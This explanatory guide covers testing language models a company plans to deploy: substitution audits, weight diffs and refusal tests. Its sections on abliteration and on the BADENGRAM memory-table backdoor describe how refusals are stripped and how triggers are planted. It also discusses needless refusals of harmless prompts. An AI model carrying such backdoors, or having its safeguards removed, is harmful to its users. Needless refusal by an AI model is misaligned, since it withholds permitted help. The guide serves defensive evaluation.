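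Pairing makes a big difference. If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, it would get a p-value of about 0.11 and might attribute the drop to chance. The result also depends on the number of flips. With 125 losses and 100 gains, the drop would still be 2.5 points, but the statistic would be only 2.8 (p ≈ 0.10).

A small p-value doesn't mean the drop is serious. Someone should read the 45 lost answers, since 45 clumsy explanations of a late fee are a smaller problem than 45 wrong tax rates.

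A large p-value doesn't show that the models are equally good either, because a short test may miss a real difference. To show that they are, Singh recommends that the tester state the largest acceptable difference in advance, then run enough prompts to rule out anything bigger. If results flip between the models on a share d of prompts and the margin is m, the test needs about 8.6 × d / m² prompts to have an 80 percent chance of succeeding when the models are truly equal. (Singh's formula uses 6.2 instead of 8.6, which gives only about a 60 percent chance because the test has to rule out a difference in either direction.) With d at 6.5 percent, the billing company would need about 1,400 prompts for a margin of two points and about 5,600 for one point. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

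### Grading with another model

Many support answers have no single correct form, so people increasingly use another language model to grade them. The grader reads the question, then either scores one answer against a list of criteria or picks the better of two. It can grade thousands of free-form answers, more than people have time to read.

Graders make systematic errors, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical sizes for three of them:

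| Error | Typical size | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring the answer in a particular position, such as the one shown first | 5–15% | Randomize the order |
| Preferring longer answers regardless of quality | 10–20% | Adjust for length |
| Preferring answers from the grader's own model family | 10–25% | Use a different grader |

Graders also reward a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. The remedies in the table help only partly. The preference for length varies by model family, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), so a correction that works for one grader may not suit another. When a grader prefers its own family's answers, it may be biased or those answers may be better, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell which. *BabelJudge* (2026) points out that graders are also less reliable in languages with less training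 text.

Adding a second model as a grader helps only to a limited extent, because it may make the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. It also warns that a grader can agree closely with people about which answers are better and still score all of them too low. If the passing mark is a fixed number, such a grader could fail answers that people would pass.

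For regression testing, the company can have the same version of the same grader mark both the reference outputs and the new ones. If the grader is equally harsh on both, the comparison changes little. But if the compressed copy gives rambling answers, a grader that favors long answers may score them higher for it. The company should also mark a hundred or so answers by hand to see how often the grader is wrong. *BabelJudge* does part of this without human marking by deliberately damaging a good answer, showing the grader both versions in both orders, and counting how often it picks the undamaged one.

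### What a run with no failures proves

For rare and serious faults, such as showing one customer another's invoice, the company hopes to see no failures, but a test run without failures doesn't prove that the model will never fail this way.

Suppose the model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 percent:

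(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The bound is 1 percent after 300 clean tests and 0.1 percent after 3,000. If the assistant handled 10,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would still mean ten monthly failures.

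A grader's mistakes weaken the upper bound on the failure rate. If the grader misses one failure in five at random, 3,000 clean results support only a bound of about 0.125 percent.

The tests also have to be independent. Thirty questions, each repeated with a hundred different customer names, provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. Passing a question in one wording also doesn't guarantee passing it in another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percent, while individual answers changed much more.

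Above all, the bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. If the company draws its 3,000 prompts at random from last year's support messages, the bound doesn't cover questions about a new product, messages in a language that last year's customers didn't use, or requests from someone trying to make the assistant misbehave. If none of the prompts contains "marigold", the test gives no bound for messages that do.

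## Is this the model it claims to be?

Saved reference outputs can reveal that a model has changed since the billing company saved them, but not that the company had the wrong model from the start. A hosting service might answer with a cheaper model than the one it bills for, and the volunteer's fine-tune might come from a different base model than the one listed on the page. With a hosted service, the company has to judge from the answers alone.

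Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity. The models could name their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about their size or quantization. A provider can also put a false name in the system prompt, and the model will usually repeat it.

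### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, then works out how often two sets from the same model would differ this much by chance.

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
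2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each source, at the same temperature.
3. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and find the share of positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average those shares within each source and between the two, and combine them into one distance.

If S is the average share of matching positions, then

distance = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service).

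The first two terms allow for run-to-run variation, since one model's answers to the same prompt differ. Suppose two reference answers match at 40 percent of positions on average, two service answers at 46 percent, and a reference answer and a service answer at 38 percent. The distance is then 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.10. Statisticians call this type of distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

To find out whether a distance of 0.10 is large, the tester draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 12 of those distances are 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.012. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues flagged any p-value below 0.05, so they would flag a faithful service about one time in 20. For real services they used a stricter threshold of 0.01, which this example would pass.

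A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It would probably flag the volunteer's model too, because an honest fine-tune also differs from its base.

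Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven did, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. But Perplexity's sample answers also varied less than the reference answers, which a sampling setting could cause without any change of model. Together AI passed every test. Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company, though the paper states that Together saw no results before publication.

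### What audits of paid services found

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the makers don't sell them. The study used LLMmap, which asks a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

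On six endpoints whose true models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent. These rates come from only three kinds of substitution, so others could be easier or harder to catch.

A correct match doesn't guarantee the expected quality. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent there, compared with 83.82 percent at Google. The study didn't establish why. A customer who checked only the closest match would have accepted all three.

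Gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account, vary just as widely. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognize models by features such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the answer was correct. On OpenAI's own service, the classifier recognized 97 percent of GPT-5's responses as GPT-5. Across the gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent.

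### Honest differences and partial substitution

Hosts can produce different text even when they run the right weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared one open-weight model across several hosts and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The paper attributes this to quantization and differences in low-level arithmetic. A failed equality test is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but it is a reason to ask the provider about its setup.

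A provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized copy answered a fifth of the requests, Model Equality Testing flagged the service about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would flag a provider that used only the claimed model.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimate the share of substituted answers by repeatedly asking for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at randomness, each in its own way, so some strings are rare from one model and common from another. Suppose 2 percent of the real model's strings are atypical in this sense, along with 62 percent of the substitute's and 20 percent of the service's. The substitute's share of the traffic is then

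(20 − 2) / (62 − 2) = 30 percent.

With 80 queries per audit, the method caught a 30 percent substitution 85 percent of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7 percent of honest cases. The detection rate covers 218 of the 272 model pairs tested. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related. This matters because a close relative is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed.

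In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) test for occasional model substitution while allowing for differences in provider settings. They run the claimed model themselves and score how improbable each of the service's answers is under it, compared with what that model would normally write. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores, whereas occasional substitution adds a few extreme ones. They adjust for the overall shift, then count the answers that score more than three standard deviations above the expected value. To decide how many to allow, they run the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and use the one that produces the largest number of extreme answers. In one setting, they flagged a service only if more than 7 of its 200 answers were extreme.

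None of the 26 ordinary endpoints in the study that served the advertised model had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The study's adaptations of Model Equality Testing and a later rank-based test detected nothing at that level of substitution. The researchers work for a company and were comparing their own method with rivals. Their method failed badly in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform. On long answers, it never detected that substitution more than 7 percent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

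In the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the tester takes one answer per prompt from the service and, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically 100 from a local copy, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Because each prompt goes to the service only once, the tester can use ordinary customer questions instead of a special set of test prompts, which a dishonest provider could recognize and send to the real model.

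A tester can run a local copy only if the model's weights are open. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, a sealed part of the processor that can certify which code and weights are running. In their trial, using it reduced total output by about 15 percent with a single request and by less than 3 percent with 64 at once. But this works only if the provider offers it and the customer trusts the chip's maker.

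### What a hash and a signature prove

If the company downloads the model, it can check the file itself by comparing the file's hash, the kind of checksum staff compare under Oxford's checklist, with the published one. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common type. If the hashes match, the company has exactly the file that the published hash describes. But an intruder who takes over the volunteer's account can replace both the file and the published hash.

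A digital signature guards against tampering by someone who controls only the web page. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, which that person doesn't have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The company still needs good reason to believe that the public key belongs to the publisher, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything.

Neither hashes nor signatures measure how similar two models are. A fine-tune's hash is unrelated to its base model's hash, so hashes can't support the volunteer's claim about the base. If the volunteer signs a statement naming the base model, the signature proves only who made the statement.

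The compressed copy can't match the volunteer's hash either, because quantization rewrites the file. The simplest solution is for the company to download the full-size version and compress it itself. It then no longer has to establish that an unknown uploader's copy is faithful.

### Inferring ancestry from weights or behavior

To test the claim about the base model, the company needs evidence that the model was derived from it. Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models, tried two methods on NVIDIA's Nemotron family, whose mixed ancestry is documented.

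Cisco's method combines five measurements of a model's weights into a similarity score. VAIL's method feeds fixed tokens into a model and produces a list of numbers that summarizes how the output scores depend on the input. The researchers found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbors in a catalog (15 of 184 models for Cisco, 100 of 1,159 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Documented base weights | Qwen share of neighbors, from weights | Qwen share of neighbors, from behavior |
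|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, and randomly shuffling the group labels almost never produced an ordering this clear (p = 0.00001 for weights and 0.00002 for behavior). Traces of a base model can therefore survive further training and a new name. The models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved somewhat like Qwen, although their weights were no closer to Qwen's than average. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the similarity, but Cisco notes that differences between the catalogs could also explain it.

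The averages hide a lot of overlap between individual models. In the weight comparison, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 percent both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's weights, so a share of 20 percent would fit either origin. Cisco therefore treats similarity as a reason to investigate further. To establish descent, it requires documents, a check of the original weights or an authoritative outside analysis.

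*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests ancestry through black-box access. A derived model should agree with its parent more than unrelated models do. For example, the billing company could give 1,000 unfinished sentences to the fine-tune, the named base model and ten unrelated models, and compare the next word each model produces. If the fine-tune agreed with the named base on 700 sentences and with none of the others on more than 450, that would be good evidence of a connection.

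The choice of unrelated models matters because two models may agree if they learned from the same data or if one learned from the other's answers. A dishonest seller can also make one model imitate another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool fingerprint audits.

### Subtracting the base model's weights

If the fine-tune and the named base have the same architecture, the company can subtract one set of weights from the other. Here is an invented row of three weights:

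| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

To measure the size of the change, the tester takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the difference, then divides it by the same quantity for the base. Here that gives 0.03 / 0.55, or about 5.5 percent. Repeating the calculation for every block of weights shows where training changed the model and by how much. This doesn't require a graphics card, because the company never has to run either model.

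A map of the differences between two models' weights, block by block, can be strong evidence of shared ancestry. Two unrelated blocks of similar overall size usually differ by about 1.4 times that size (the square root of 2), so a difference of 1 or 2 percent throughout the model would be very hard to explain without a common origin. A large difference is less conclusive, because someone can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, which makes a plain subtraction meaningless.

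The pattern of differences in the weights also offers some clues about how the volunteer trained the model. One common low-cost method leaves differences that a pair of much smaller tables of numbers can reproduce almost exactly. If the model's page describes that method but the differences can't be reproduced this way, the company should ask what else happened to the weights.

But the company can't tell from the difference in weights what the change does. Training on support conversations, training that weakens refusals, and training that makes the model respond in French to "marigold" can all leave small differences spread over the same layers. The size of the difference is also a poor measure of danger, since a large change may only affect tone. Researchers can search the difference for a trigger, but that takes more work than subtracting one set of weights from the other.

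### A backdoor outside the main weights

The comparison also has to cover everything the model learned. Some recent models have a large memory table in addition to their main weights. As the model processes text, it uses the last few tokens to look up values in this table and adds them to its internal calculations. Another set of weights, called the mixing weights here, controls how strongly and in what form those values enter.

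In *BADENGRAM* (September 2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues planted backdoors by altering this memory system's table entries, its mixing weights, or both, while leaving the main weights unchanged. They first used a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, which they had trained to choose among five tools. The attack success rate was 96.6 percent. The backdoor activated on 0.1 percent of matching inputs without the trigger, and clean accuracy was 99.6 percent. Restoring the original stored values or shutting off the memory reduced the success rate to at most 0.32 percent, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

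The next test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-size open-weight model, with a backdoor meant to switch off its refusals. With the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8 percent of requests in one standard set and 64.0 percent in another, compared with 0.9 and 0.0 percent without it. The backdoor was much less reliable than in the tiny model, but it required changing only 0.019 percent of the weights, all of them mixing weights. A tester who compared the main weights and the table with the original model's would have found no difference in either.

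If the company expected an exact copy of the original, a hash of the complete download would expose the change. Fogel and colleagues also provide a tool that checks the memory system before the model loads. Some designs let a publisher distribute the memory table as a separate file, which a company might forget to check. If the company expected a fine-tune, comparing hashes wouldn't help, because they would differ from the base model's even without tampering. Subtracting all of the base model's weights from the fine-tune's would reveal that the mixing weights had changed, but the volunteer's honest training on support conversations could also have changed them.

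## Has a fine-tune or merge lost its safety behavior?

The billing company can compare weights to see where the volunteer changed the base model, but it has to send the model dangerous requests to learn whether it still refuses them. This matters even for a billing assistant, because somebody will eventually ask it for a fake invoice or an email that impersonates a supplier.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken those refusals, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn. Some people also remove them on purpose.

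### Deliberate removal

While a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A direction is a particular pattern in those numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in 13 open models to a single direction. Without that pattern, the models largely stopped refusing. Abliteration is an edit to the weights that prevents a model from producing the pattern. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) describes it as the standard method behind popular "uncensored" models. The edit is permanent, so users don't need a clever prompt to get past the model's refusals.

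Modifying a model can remove nearly all of its safety behavior. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, describes a test in which the AI safety company Alice gave six models 110 dangerous requests before and after their safety behavior was stripped. The stripped versions complied with 96 to 100 percent of the requests. NVIDIA's Nemotron went from refusing every request to refusing none.

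Other models keep some refusals. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, applied the same kind of edit to 24 models and found that a few, including Mistral Large, resisted it. They also selectively removed refusals from Kimi K2. On their own prompts, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 percent, but it still refused every request for explicit content and between 44 and 88 percent of requests in the other four categories. A tester who tried only explicit content would have found nothing wrong. On a second set of prompts, from public collections, the refusal rate for cybercrime requests fell only from 88 to 51 percent, so the apparent damage depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

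### How common stripped models are

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names. Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, had counted 8,159 in September. These models are a small part of the hub, which held 3.27 million public model repositories when Düzgün (2026) scanned it in November. That scan, described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five repositories with malware or altered templates.

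Other counts use different definitions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges separately. Producers released about 89 originals a month until a tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

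The compressed copies matter to the billing company because it found one. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies that 10a Labs counted. One of these accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6 percent of them uncensored, so a buyer can learn little about a particular file from the uploader's name.

Many makers advertise the removal of safety behavior in the model's name because their users want it, but other disclosure is inconsistent. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models and found Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audience" flag on only 16.5 percent of them. In the 10a Labs data, 21 percent of the originals had no indication of how their makers had removed the safety behavior. 10a Labs searched largely for telltale words, so it could easily have missed modified models whose pages used none, and nobody knows how many of these exist. A merge can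 also hide the removal, because its page may list a modified parent under a name the buyer doesn't recognize.

A model's presence on Hugging Face doesn't mean the company has approved it. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, and in October it removed one that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November.

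### What stripping costs in ability

If removing a model's safety behavior ("abliteration") made it noticeably less capable, ordinary task tests might reveal the change. The security company Tracebit found evidence of such a decline in September 2026, when it set AI agents to attack a practice network in Amazon's cloud. According to Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, agents running the original Qwen3.8 27B gained administrator access in 20.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent for agents running abliterated builds. The abliterated builds also took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action.

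There were only 82 runs, and the percentages are consistent with 8 successes in 39 runs for the original and 1 in 43 for the abliterated builds. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. However, the abliterated release also came with a chat template containing standing instructions never to refuse, and Tracebit writes that it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone.

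Hadetskyi and colleagues found almost no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The worst of their 24 models dropped by 2.8 percentage points and the rest by at most 0.6. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, an individual's comparison of stripped versions of one Gemma 4 model, found that the loss depended heavily on the edit. Some versions lost almost nothing, while the worst lost 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, and 20.9 on the GSM8K maths problems. Breaking into a network takes many steps in the right order, so a model could get worse at it and still answer multiple-choice questions as well as before.

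Removing a model's refusals can also change its judgment. Fafuła had two models and their abliterated versions make 21,600 weekly predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, giving each pair the same analysts' notes. The abliterated Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen3 7.4 points more often. The originals never refused the task, so the edit had affected something besides refusals. The abliterated models still followed the required answer format every time. A company that used an abliterated model to estimate which customers would pay late could get more optimistic estimates than the original would give, even with no drop in benchmark scores.

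### Accidental loss from harmless training

The volunteer may not have meant to remove refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that training on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behavior. Recent papers such as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trace the concern to that paper.

Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safety behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 examples from public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then gave them the harmful requests in a test called HEx-PHI. Even when the examples were chosen to conflict least with the models' safety training, the models gave harmful answers to more than 52 percent of the requests. Randomly chosen examples did more damage, so choosing the data carefully helped but fell far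 short of preventing the loss.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety behavior. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with "I can't help with that" seldom goes on to help, but a support model trained to open every reply with an offer of assistance may no longer refuse. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which further training can easily disturb.

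The same paper points out that filters for harmful training data don't catch harmless examples that have this effect. So even if the volunteer published every support conversation and the company found nothing objectionable, it would still have to test the finished model.

### Inheritance in a merge

In a merge, the outcome depends partly on how far each parent has moved from their common base. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, made two fine-tunes of Google's small Gemma 3 1B. They trained one to grade medical requests by harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The original refused 28.7 percent of harmful test prompts, the grading model 0.8 percent and the refusing model 88.0 percent. (The grading model's low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it gave dangerous help. It had learned to answer with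 a grade, which counts as neither a refusal nor assistance.)

The researchers then merged the two by four common methods, giving each parent equal weight:

| Training of the refusing parent | Harmful prompts that parent refused | Harmful prompts the merges refused |
|---|---|---|
| About 262,000 examples | 88.0% | 81–85% |
| About 9,000 examples | 77.0% | 29–69% |

In the first case, the refusing parent's changes to the weights were four to five times as large as the other parent's, and the merged models mostly kept its refusals. With less training, its changes were smaller. That parent then refused somewhat less often, but the merged models lost many more refusals than its decline would suggest. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of parents. Still, anyone who merges a lightly trained safe model with a heavily trained unsafe one has good reason to expect the merged model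 to lose refusals.

A chat model can also lose safety when someone merges it with its base model, the version not yet trained for conversation. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with two models and found that scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell as the base model's share grew. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, barely changed. The models had become less restrained but knew about as much as before, so a knowledge test like WMDP is unsuitable for detecting lost refusals.

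That paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk to the world, because it is at least as safe as the raw version, which anyone can already download. But the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merge may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did. Either way, the billing company would be giving customers the merge in place of a normal chat model, so it has to test the merge itself, however well the parents did.

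### What quantization does to refusals

Compression can shift refusals in either direction, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a study in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in copies that used the common AWQ and GPTQ formats or had only 2 or 3 bits per weight. The rates changed by no more than 3 points in any copy that used Q4_K_M, another popular format with roughly 4 bits per weight. In the paper's own tests, 8-bit copies showed no clear change, while some 4-bit copies of two small models did.

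Compression tends to break the refusals that were weakest in the full-size model. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in right and wrong answers, with compression mostly changing those that beat the alternatives by a narrow margin. If the company tests the volunteer's full-size model and then uses a compressed copy, it should repeat the refusal test on the copy.

### The paired refusal test

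The same test detects all these losses. The company sends the same harmful and harmless prompts to both the base model and the candidate, then compares the refusals. The comparison shows whether the candidate has stopped refusing harmful prompts and whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones, which would make the assistant annoying or useless.

Both models need the same engine, settings and standing instructions, and the company should check the text that reaches them. Fafuła had to discard an entire run because a stripped Gemma 4 came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, much as vLLM had garbled Kimi K2's. If the candidate has its own template, the company can run it again with the base model's template. If the missing refusals come back, the candidate's template was causing the problem.

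Several public prompt sets are in common use:

| Prompt set | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Blunt requests for harmful help | Refusal of obvious misuse |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests sorted by type | Refusal by category |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe requests in dozens of narrow categories | Gaps in what a model refuses |
| HEx-PHI | Requests that AI companies' usage policies forbid | Often, safety lost in fine-tuning |
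| CyberSecEval | Security requests, including legitimate ones since version 2 | Help with attacks, and needless refusals |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised harmful requests and harmless requests | Refusal under disguise, and needless refusals |
| XSTest | Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and harmful counterparts | Mainly needless refusals |

Makers can train on public prompts, and none of these sets was written for billing software, so the company should add perhaps a hundred prompts of its own, in pairs that share a subject. One prompt in a pair might ask how to make a forged invoice look genuine, and the other how to recognize a forged invoice.

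Here is an example with invented numbers. The company sends 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to the base model, the volunteer's fine-tune and a merge that it is also considering:

| Prompts refused | Base model | Fine-tune | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful | 276 (92%) | 213 (71%) | 285 (95%) |
| 300 harmless | 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) | 66 (22%) |

The base model refused 69 harmful prompts that the fine-tune helped with, and the fine-tune refused 6 that the base model helped with. McNemar's statistic is (69 − 6)² / 75 ≈ 53, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The company should look at which refusals were lost. If 40 of the 69 concerned fraud, that is enough reason to reject the fine-tune, because fraud is the misuse its customers are most likely to attempt.

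The merge would look safest of the three if the company tested only harmful prompts, but it refuses more than one in five legitimate questions. Similarly, in the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, the four merges with the heavily trained parent refused 19 to 27 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 percent for the original model.

Comparing a fine-tune or merge with its base model isn't enough by itself, because the base model may refuse too few harmful prompts. In one test, the original model refused fewer than a third of them, so a fine-tune that matched it would not be safe. The company therefore needs to set a minimum refusal rate as well as a limit on how far the rate can fall from the base model's, with stricter limits for the categories it cares about most. Even a good result mostly covers direct requests. People can often persuade a model to answer requests it would otherwise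 refuse, and red-teaming is needed to find out how easily.

### How keyword scoring misleads

Running 600 short prompts through each model is quick, but judging the answers takes longer, so testers often use a program to search for typical refusal phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, counts an answer as a refusal if its first 20 characters contain a phrase such as "sorry" or "as an AI". The paper reports a manual check that the list covered the refusals observed, but the list may not work for another model or language.

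The worst error is counting help as a refusal. A model may apologize, warn that the request is dangerous and then answer it in full. *Safety Offset Learning* cites work in which researchers trained a model to refuse first and then comply, and a program that read only the opening words would count that model's answers as refusals. Models that write out their reasoning cause a related problem, because the reasoning may contain refusal wording even when the model goes on to help. Hadetskyi and colleagues removed the reasoning before they searched for their 31 phrases.

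Keyword scoring also misses real refusals, such as "Let's talk about something else." An empty or garbled answer contains no apology, so it counts as compliance, which makes a broken model look dangerous.

If, in the invented example, 24 of the fine-tune's helpful answers to harmful prompts began with an apology and 6 of its real refusals used unlisted wording, the program would count 213 + 24 − 6 = 231 refusals, or 77 percent instead of 71. The fine-tune would then pass if the company had set a minimum of 75 percent.

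It's better to ask whether each answer gives the help the prompt requested, and to sort answers into refusals, real help and neither. A language model can do the first sorting if it reads each answer to the end. People should then check a sample, along with every prompt on which the base model and the candidate differ. In the example, that means reading 75 pairs of answers to harmful prompts, which takes about half a day.

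### When missing refusals are the point

Some buyers want a model that fails this test because their security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and standard models often refuse to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from an officially sanctioned cyber defense competition and found that telling the model the work was authorized didn't reliably reduce refusals, and may have increased them. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a security company, stripped Kimi K2 of its safety behavior to get a better model for authorized attacks.

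商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a startup named Abliteration already sells a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for red-teaming and testing agents. It still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American firms were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. The developer of one stripping tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip models themselves but thought that offering stripped models to everyone made matters worse.

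The case for using a stripped model in security work is good, but it doesn't extend to a customer-facing assistant. If the billing company's security staff want one, they can run it separately in a sandbox, which also limits the harm if whoever stripped it added a backdoor. They can use the same paired test with different passing scores, requiring the model to help with authorized security work but still refuse requests such as help making chemical weapons.

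## Does a code-writing model produce insecure or sabotaged code?

The billing company's programmers also want the assistant to write code, and a refusal test does little to show whether that code is secure. A request for a login page is harmless, but the model could write a page that works normally and also lets strangers in. Every model sometimes writes such code, and a model with a backdoor may write it whenever its trigger appears.

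The company can seldom tell from a flaw in code whether somebody planted it, so it needs to know how often a comparable model makes such mistakes anyway. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model about the size of the volunteer's model. Its Python answers worked on 88 percent of tasks, but they were both working and secure on only 56 percent. It would therefore not be unusual if a third of the working answers from the volunteer's model were exploitable. A rate well above the base model's, or one that jumps under a particular condition, would be grounds for suspicion.

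### How testers judge code

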